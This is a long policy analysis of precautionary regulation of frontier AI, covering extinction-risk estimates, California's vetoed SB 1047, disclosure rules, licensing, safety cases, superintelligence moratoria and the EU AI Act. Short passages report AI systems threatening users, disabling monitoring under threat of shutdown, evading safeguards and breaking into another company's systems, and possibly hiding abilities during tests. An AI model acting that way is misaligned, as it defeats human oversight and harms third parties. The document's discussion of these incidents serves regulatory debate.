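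Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

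That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

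They also argue that a government acts illegitimately when it limits people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, it places a real burden on people who use such models and, on this view, owes them an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probability estimates are too weak to support a law. But the precautionary principle is meant for cases without usable probabilities, so the lack of a good estimate is no reason to wait. Without one, nobody can show that the danger is negligible either. Their argument about legitimacy is stronger, though how strong depends on how restrictive the law is, since a ban on open release needs a much better justification than a duty to report test results.

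### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million to develop, according to *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary critical of the veto. Combined with accounts from the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and the governor's own message, its main provisions were as follows:

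1. Developers had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, which they could largely design themselves.
2. They had to give their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control did harm or put the public in imminent danger.
3. They had to be able to turn those models off.
4. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would oversee the development of the models.

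Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he wanted companies to adopt safety protocols. But he thought the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He also objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He added that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so strict standards would apply even to a large system's most basic functions.

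Newsom's reasons don't fit together well. The danger from small models was itself a prediction, and it supports covering more models, not vetoing a bill that covered some. His point about high-risk settings is better, since an error matters more in a hospital than in a recipe app. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't know every use in advance, and a model that writes recipes may also write malicious software. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* adds that his call for safety protocols is hard to reconcile with rejecting a bill that mainly required companies to adopt one.

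### How a high standard can keep evidence from appearing

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues, and others who want more evidence first. They accept that evidence should guide policy, but object to treating the evidence that happens to exist as a fair picture of the risks.

A lawmaker who acts only on observed harm will tend to neglect dangers that are subtle or have no precedent. Researchers can easily detect when a language model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the same model may keep making subtler associations that are harder to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

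Developers also control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions behind it, so other researchers could learn little from the episode. Companies have a reason not to write about such problems even internally, because lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in a lawsuit.

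Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 proposal did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about these ties, although the ties don't refute the argument.

They conclude that demanding strong evidence before passing any rule can be self-defeating. A legislature that won't require disclosure until it has seen the facts in a company's files may wait indefinitely. They compare this demand with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse such calls, but not how often they do, because it draws on famous cases in which the doubters were wrong, as does the European Environment Agency's first collection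 of neglected warnings.

Their solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits *what* developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits *how* they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a matter of process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For process rules, they argue, it is a reason to act, because those rules produce the evidence. They propose fifteen:

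| What the rules would provide | Proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Knowledge of which models exist | Registration of frontier models, including those used only in-house; a record of each model's scale and intended uses; a record of computing resources |
| Knowledge of the dangers | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; records of security measures; records of any shutdown procedures |
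| Knowledge of effects in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Reasons to keep honest records | Full access for the authorities and redacted copies for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's records with its competitors'; protection for whistleblowers |

In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the European Union had adopted fourteen of the fifteen measures at least in part. Britain and Canada had only one of them, a government institute.

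### Do duties to produce evidence escape the objections to precaution?

Rules that require AI companies to file risk assessments mostly avoid the objections to precaution. Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis doesn't apply, because a company that files an assessment can still release its model. The rules also apply whatever the suspected danger is, so they don't depend on a disputed probability of extinction. They even strengthen the case for delaying stricter laws, because waiting is valuable only if the government learns something in the meantime, and it can learn from the assessments.

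Thresholds are also easier to defend in registration rules than in bans. Newsom objected to using a model's cost to judge its danger, and Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in American and European rules. Casper and colleagues concede that cost and computing power can be poor measures of risk. But if a registration rule covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in unnecessary forms, whereas a ban based on the same threshold could keep a useful product off the market.

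Casper and colleagues are too quick to generalise from registration to all fifteen rules. An independent assessment takes time and money, which small companies will find harder to spare. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. Those promises suggest that the largest companies can afford the rules, but they are little evidence that smaller ones can, so a threshold that exempts smaller companies remains important.

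Some of the rules would also change what developers do. If a court could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, a company with weaker safeguards would probably strengthen them, because it would expect to lose lawsuits. Casper and colleagues hope for this "race to the top". It may well be a good policy, but it amounts to a safety standard enforced through the courts, and someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has a fair reason to oppose it.

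SB 1047 also combined process requirements with ones that went further. Its requirement that developers publish a protocol was mostly a matter of process. Its requirement that they be able to turn a model off went beyond Casper and colleagues' list, under which developers would only have to document any shutdown procedures they have. A legislator who accepted their distinction could have supported the publication requirement at once and asked for more evidence about the shutdown requirement.

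Industry may fear that disclosure will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers that bans are necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A more serious problem is that nobody may be able to act on the evidence when it arrives. If an assessment finds the day before release that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a duty to report does not stop the release. Someone also needs the authority to refuse it, which governance before deployment would provide.

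### Between waiting and prohibiting

After the veto, Newsom asked for a report on how California should govern AI. He chose three people to lead it, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-signed the 2024 proposal. Li had also criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

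They define evidence to include simulations, tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and lessons from the history of other technologies, as well as observed harm. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

One of the paper's historical cases is the internet. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about poor computer security since at least the 1970s, but the network's basic design became too entrenched to secure properly. The paper also describes how tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking, and how ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63–83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

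The tobacco and oil cases are good arguments for disclosure but weaker ones for acting on predictions about AI, because the companies' scientists already had strong evidence. Climate models also rest on well-understood physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI has no comparable theory.

Tests of the models themselves are more relevant. In one, outside evaluators set up a scenario in which OpenAI's o1 model appeared to be monitored and to face shutdown if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues concede that such results probably don't indicate immediate danger. A staged test also can't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. But the European judges in *Pfizer* did not require proof of harm, and for some AI risks, lawmakers now have roughly the kind of evidence those judges accepted.

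The recommendations, which resemble Casper and colleagues' list, include public information about safety practices and pre-release tests, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events. They are partly a response to how little companies disclose. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average transparency score was 31% on measures to reduce risks and 15% on the effects of models in use. Several people who had asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 helped make the case for rules that would produce such evidence, which suggests that the two camps disagree more about restrictions than about disclosure.

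Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature methods for managing AI risks could be decades away. Researchers may also be unable to measure how much AI helps someone make a weapon until models exist that clearly provide such help, and by then the danger may already be significant. He therefore finds it unrealistic either to halt AI until the methods are mature or to leave it unregulated until then.

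Karnofsky suggests that companies develop safety rules the way they develop software, by releasing an early version and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its tests find a specific dangerous ability. Google DeepMind called its first such framework exploratory and said it expected to change it. Karnofsky wants critics to focus less on the weak justification for early versions and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve open questions. He thinks governments should encourage companies to develop and keep revising these commitments instead of imposing detailed rules.

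Making early measures easy to revise is a sensible answer to the fear of entrenching bad rules. But a company can weaken a promise as easily as it can strengthen one, and it will be most tempted to do so when a safeguard delays a valuable product. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring companies to publish and explain each change, while letting them improve the technical details.

*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes that lawmakers start with the interests AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and set duties to protect them across different technologies. This would avoid a separate statute for each new product, such as the 2025 American law on nonconsensual intimate images, and would give legislatures a reason to act that doesn't depend on predictions about future models. The approach is less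 helpful with unprecedented dangers such as a man-made epidemic, because people agree that the law should protect against one but disagree about whether AI makes one more likely.

### What the incidents of 2026 settle

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, during OpenAI's own security tests. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around their developers' safeguards. AI systems that evade their safeguards and attack outside computers are therefore no longer a purely hypothetical danger.

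The hack happened during internal testing, so it also counts against relying only on evidence gathered after release. A law that required incident reports only for products on the market would not have covered it. The rules that Casper and colleagues propose could have covered it, since they would register models whether or not the public can use them. The tests meant to provide evidence of danger caused some of the harm themselves. SRM researchers would face the same problem in a large field trial.

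It is less clear whether stricter rules would have helped. OpenAI had safeguards and its models got round them, so a legal duty to write and follow a safety protocol might not have prevented the attack. ITIF could also argue that people noticed the problem, survived it and can now design a targeted solution. That is a fair reading of this incident, but the first serious failure of another kind may not be as mild.

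The hack also does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Lawmakers could still make that claim today. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities still holds too, because one break-in does not provide the missing theory or a set of comparable events.

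Homeland Security News Wire also discusses a case involving a much more familiar kind of harm. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. A settlement is not a court's finding that the chatbot caused his death. But the case supports Newsom's view that lawmakers should consider how people use a system as well as how much it cost to build, because a bill written to prevent catastrophes would have done little for a single vulnerable user.

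## What precautionary rules have been proposed for frontier AI?

A developer required to disclose a model's dangers may still be free to release it. Other proposals would restrict what developers can train or release. The milder ones would require a company to get a regulator's approval for each powerful new model. The stricter ones would ban anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists agreed it was safe.

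Some advocates apply the environmental rule to AI unchanged. Kyler, in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, quotes the Wingspread Statement and wants AI developers to bear the burden of proof. He doesn't specify what they would have to prove, or to whom. Licensing proposals are largely attempts to specify both.

### Licences for frontier models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and perhaps another before developing one. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

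A licence required only for release might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before then and companies use new models internally while they are still testing them. Some American laws already control development in other fields for similar reasons. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

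Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only if evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. The models of 2023 did not seem dangerous enough to them, so they did not want licences straight away. They also warned that rules made too early could become hard to change, that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead, and that regulators without expertise tend to be captured by the industry. They therefore thought governments should first build up standards, tests and staff.

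The evidence of potential harm is stronger now. Anthropic initially held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. People still disagree about whether milder rules are enough.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea of a licence into a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

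1. A developer that plans to train a model with more computing power than a set threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow during training, and lets the regulator verify its safety and security measures.
2. While the model trains under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
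3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the company may deploy it and the safety measures it must keep up afterwards.

According to *Certified Safe*, American commercial flights had killed only two people since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, and excludes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX while relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. Aircraft inspectors also know from decades of accidents what to look for, but for frontier AI, *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them among the hardest problems.

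The history of drug approval shows how a short review deadline can weaken a requirement to prove safety. In 1937 an American company tested a liquid antibiotic for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. An overworked regulator may run out of time before it finds a flaw. An AI regulator would face the same problem if several companies each submitted a new model every few months.

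### How a safety case would work

A developer could apply for approval with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s. The developer writes the argument and the regulator checks it for flaws, whereas in the procedure in *Certified Safe*, the regulator writes the requirements.

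Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public through its website, and the main fear is that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company's central claim is that the release will not noticeably increase this danger. It could argue that the model cannot help, citing a trial in which novices using the model do no better than novices using a search engine. Or it could concede that the model can help and argue that its safeguards would prevent novices from getting that help, for instance because filters block the relevant requests and hired attackers have failed to get past them.

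The company must also state its assumptions, which may include that the testers tried hard enough, that nobody will steal the model, and that the model did not recognise the test and hide its abilities. The regulator can reject the case if any necessary assumption lacks support. Approval covers only the stated use, so the company would need a new case to let people download the model later, because users could then remove the filters.

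Tests can support only modest claims about how rarely something fails. If a filter blocks 300 out of 300 randomly chosen attempts, a company can be about 95% confident that it lets through fewer than one in 100, since a filter with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of blocking all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To claim a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about three million attempts without a failure. Real attackers also look for weak points instead of choosing requests at random.

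A second filter helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent filters that each miss 1 in 100 attempts would together miss 1 in 10,000, but if the same tricks defeat both, they would still miss 1 in 100. A regulator would therefore spend much of its time checking whether the safeguards are independent.

Companies may be unable to write a convincing safety case for some dangers, in which case requiring one amounts to a ban. The strictness of the regime depends on what counts as "safe enough", which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

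### What Congress considered in 2026

The Trump administration has ruled out licensing for now. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), but the order President Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary review of new models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The government would license the reviewers, not the models. It could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development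 if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

This power places the burden of proof on the government. A company could train and release a model until officials concluded that catastrophe was imminent. That test is hard to meet, because a court might not consider the danger imminent if a model could help someone build a weapon over the next two years.

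Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, discussed a plan closer to prior approval. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also considered how the government might block a release, which the company could challenge in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by the end of September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November election.

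| Proposal | Trigger | Stage controlled | Burden of proof | Who decides | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | A model that could severely endanger public safety | Wide release, possibly development | Developer | A government regulator | Meeting the safety standards |
| Certification (*Certified Safe*) | Computing power above a threshold | Training, release and later use | Developer | A regulator modelled on the FAA | Passing the agreed experiments |
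| Power to suspend (WLRN on the FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development | Government | Commerce secretary | Implied: the danger has passed |
| Senate talks (Reuters) | A model the government considers unsafe | Release | Developer on reasonable care; undecided on blocking a release | Government, with review by a court | Undecided, though a company could win in court |

Other bills would require developers to be able to shut a model down. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track one in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected that the duty was so broad it might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that this would cause more delay. A shutdown duty still allows a dangerous model onto the market,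 but it can limit the harm, which weakens the case for delaying release. That depends on someone noticing the harm early, and a company cannot switch off copies that others have stolen or downloaded.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build their successors. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

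### Is licensing too broad and too powerful?

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks that leaving frontier AI unregulated is unlikely to work, but he rejects licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one agency could deal with all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power, and expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency.

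A good answer to the objection about scope is that a licence doesn't have to cover every risk. Ball himself picks out a few serious categories for companies to report on, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons. A licensing agency could test for those and leave everything else to the courts and other regulators. *Certified Safe* adds that there would be few applications, because few companies can afford to train such models. But people might take a narrow licence, covering only two or three dangers, as a general guarantee of safety.

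The objection that a regulator would concentrate power is harder to answer. *Certified Safe* quotes a description of the FDA as the "world's most powerful regulatory agency", and an AI regulator might control a technology with even wider uses. Officials could favour one company or punish another for its politics. An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams argues for licensing but warns that no administration should be able to use licences to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models.

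The US government can already stop a release without a licensing law. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. A statute with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would probably constrain officials more than improvised controls do.

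Ball would rather have a national transparency standard, government tests for security risks, and private organisations that inspect developers and check their safety claims. This would spread power more widely, but the inspectors could only report what they found. They would also have a reason to be lenient if the developers chose and paid them.

The essay in Common Dreams proposes requiring frontier developers to get a federal licence before selling shares to the public. The licence would require insurance and independent evaluation before deployment, and would give public authorities the power to pause training. Its author argues that no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards. That is a good reason to act in advance, but a share offering is an odd trigger, since a company that stayed private could train the same model. The essay also claims that licensing made the nuclear industry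 safer without destroying it, but many critics blame licensing for how few reactors American companies have built since the 1970s.

For now, Ball's approach suits most of the risks better, because a regulator without reliable tests would approve or refuse models almost arbitrarily. The argument for a licence is strongest where the harm would be irreversible and the tests are already fairly good. Better tests would strengthen that argument, and they are also the main thing Ball's inspectors would need.

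### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed it on the institute's website. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

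The prohibition has conditions, so it is a moratorium, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. But the Statement doesn't name anyone who could certify that the conditions are met.

Suppose 85 out of 100 experts say a plan to build superintelligence is safe. Whether that is a "broad consensus" depends partly on who chose the experts, since many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that want to build it. It also depends on whether the 15 who disagree have found a specific flaw. An international panel like the one behind the *International AI Safety Report* could assess the evidence, but governments would have to give it a new mandate and agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough.

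A deeper problem is that scientists would have to agree before superintelligence existed, relying on theory and on tests of weaker systems. They may never agree that those results apply to superintelligence, and the moratorium would then last indefinitely. People who think the danger is grave can accept that outcome, but they should state that they accept it.

Public support is easier to measure but not much easier to certify. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the Institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% preferred the status quo. This shows support for imposing a prohibition but gives little indication of what would persuade people to lift it. A national poll also doesn't measure the views of people in other countries, who would share the risk. One workable arrangement would be for a scientific panel to report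 its findings and for elected legislatures to vote on them, so that identifiable people would be accountable for the decision.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The ban would go further than the Statement because they define superintelligence to include systems that only match human abilities. It would also have no conditions for ending, although a later Congress could repeal it.

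### A treaty to halt development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a treaty that would turn such a prohibition into enforceable limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the computation companies may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

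| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

These limits would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

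A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a legal training run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because inspectors can find and count the thousands of chips that frontier training needs, but a better training method can be sent by email. The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect banned research.

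The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. Members would track new chips, monitor their use, and pressure countries outside the agreement, starting with measures such as sanctions. If necessary, they would disrupt projects to build superintelligence.

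The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The council would govern the agreement, so two rival governments would at first hold most of the power to decide when the halt ended. They might relax the limits together for commercial or military reasons while scientists still had doubts. If each had a veto, either could keep the halt in place after the evidence had improved. Unlike the Statement, the treaty names a decision-maker, but it gives the public no direct say.

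Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here, because nobody can show that the figure is 10% rather than 1% or 0.1%. But the argument requires only a credible chance well above what regulators tolerate elsewhere, though critics dispute that too. The drafters admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and expose sensitive information. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

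Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain could help create one. He cites treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and Britain's early rules for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The treaties show that rivals can agree on limits, but they covered existing weapons with known effects. The IVF precedent is a better argument for licensing than for a moratorium, because Britain's 1990 law, passed twelve years after the first IVF birth, set up an authority that licenses clinics and research.

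### Are states already obliged to regulate?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states don't need a new treaty to have a duty to act. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but experts generally agree that the probability is not zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. Where delay could have irreversible consequences, scientific doubt does not excuse it, and this applies to any threat to humanity's existence.
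3. Under human rights law, states have a duty to protect the right to life, which can require them to take active measures.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even while its probability is unknown.

The second step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated". International courts have accepted precaution mainly as part of the care that states must take to prevent environmental harm, which is much narrower than a general principle that covers software.

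The United Nations Human Rights Committee has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. A government could reply that extinction by AI is speculation, and Druzin and colleagues need the precautionary principle to answer that objection. After the incidents of 2026, a government would find it harder to dismiss the threat of AI systems attacking hospital computers as speculation. The right to life may therefore already require some regulation of AI without the precautionary principle, but for familiar dangers and not for extinction.

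The first step also needs strengthening. The *Pfizer* judges would not have accepted a merely non-zero chance of harm. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The survey is evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but a court would probably also want a plausible account of how such a catastrophe could happen.

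Even if the whole argument succeeded, a state could still choose from a wide range of measures. A government could claim to have complied by requiring developers to report risks and keep a means of shutting models down. The argument is strongest against governments that do nothing, and is little help in choosing between a licence and a treaty.

### Preparing to slow down

The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, propose building the means to slow AI development before anyone needs them. This is close to governance before deployment, because people can support it without agreeing that a slowdown is necessary now.

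Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies.
2. The companies coordinate the pace of development.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

Outside evaluators could find dangers that appear while a model is still in internal use, but a company could ignore their findings unless the evaluators also had the authority to stop work. Coordination is meant to help companies that would slow down only if their rivals did. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause on that condition. But competitors that agree to restrain development may violate antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

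Amodei's proposal is vague about when a slowdown should begin and end. A company that had fallen behind might see danger in its rivals' models sooner than in its own. Abilities agreed in advance, such as carrying out major cyber-attacks without help, would be a fairer trigger.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may want it because they are in a race, and each company may prefer a limit on everyone to slowing down alone. They may also want it because rules can protect established companies from new competitors. Trump has also shown little enthusiasm for the third step. According to the Common Dreams essay, after his September summit with Xi Jinping he agreed only to a channel for communicating about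 AI incidents and rejected wider cooperation with China.

The essay considers voluntary promises practically worthless because companies have such strong financial reasons not to pause. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so it would owe some $414 billion even if it slowed down. The essay therefore calls for a legal power to pause training that no such contract can override. It argues that Congress should create this power before Anthropic sells shares to the public, because afterwards millions of households with pension and index funds would stand to lose from a slowdown.

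## What must AI developers do today before they release a model?

As of December 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the European Union or the United States without government approval, but it has to test the model, document how it manages the risks and publish some of its findings. Some of these duties come from statutes and others from promises. Most decisions this year to pause or hold back a model were based on promises.

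### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models face the strictest duties when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten times the level at which the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since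 2 August 2026.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a general framework for managing risks and a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the company can release the model without waiting for anyone to accept the report. The Commission's strongest powers apply once a model is on the market. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

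The code, unlike the Act, refers to the precautionary principle by name. Its signatories recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that nobody can yet fully assess from the available data. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, so the EU's clearest statement of precaution about frontier AI covers only the companies that signed. EU judges treat precaution as a general principle in health and environmental cases, so they might still interpret the Act in light of it.

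The Act covers much less of what happens inside a company. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also generally excludes a model that a company uses only for its own work, unless that work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that incidents in controlled test environments may therefore not be covered by the law.

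Huijts's reading is hard to dispute if the company never puts the model on the market, but it is less certain if the company goes on to sell it. The Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, and signatories of the code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Commission could therefore ask how a company had managed the dangers during training.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

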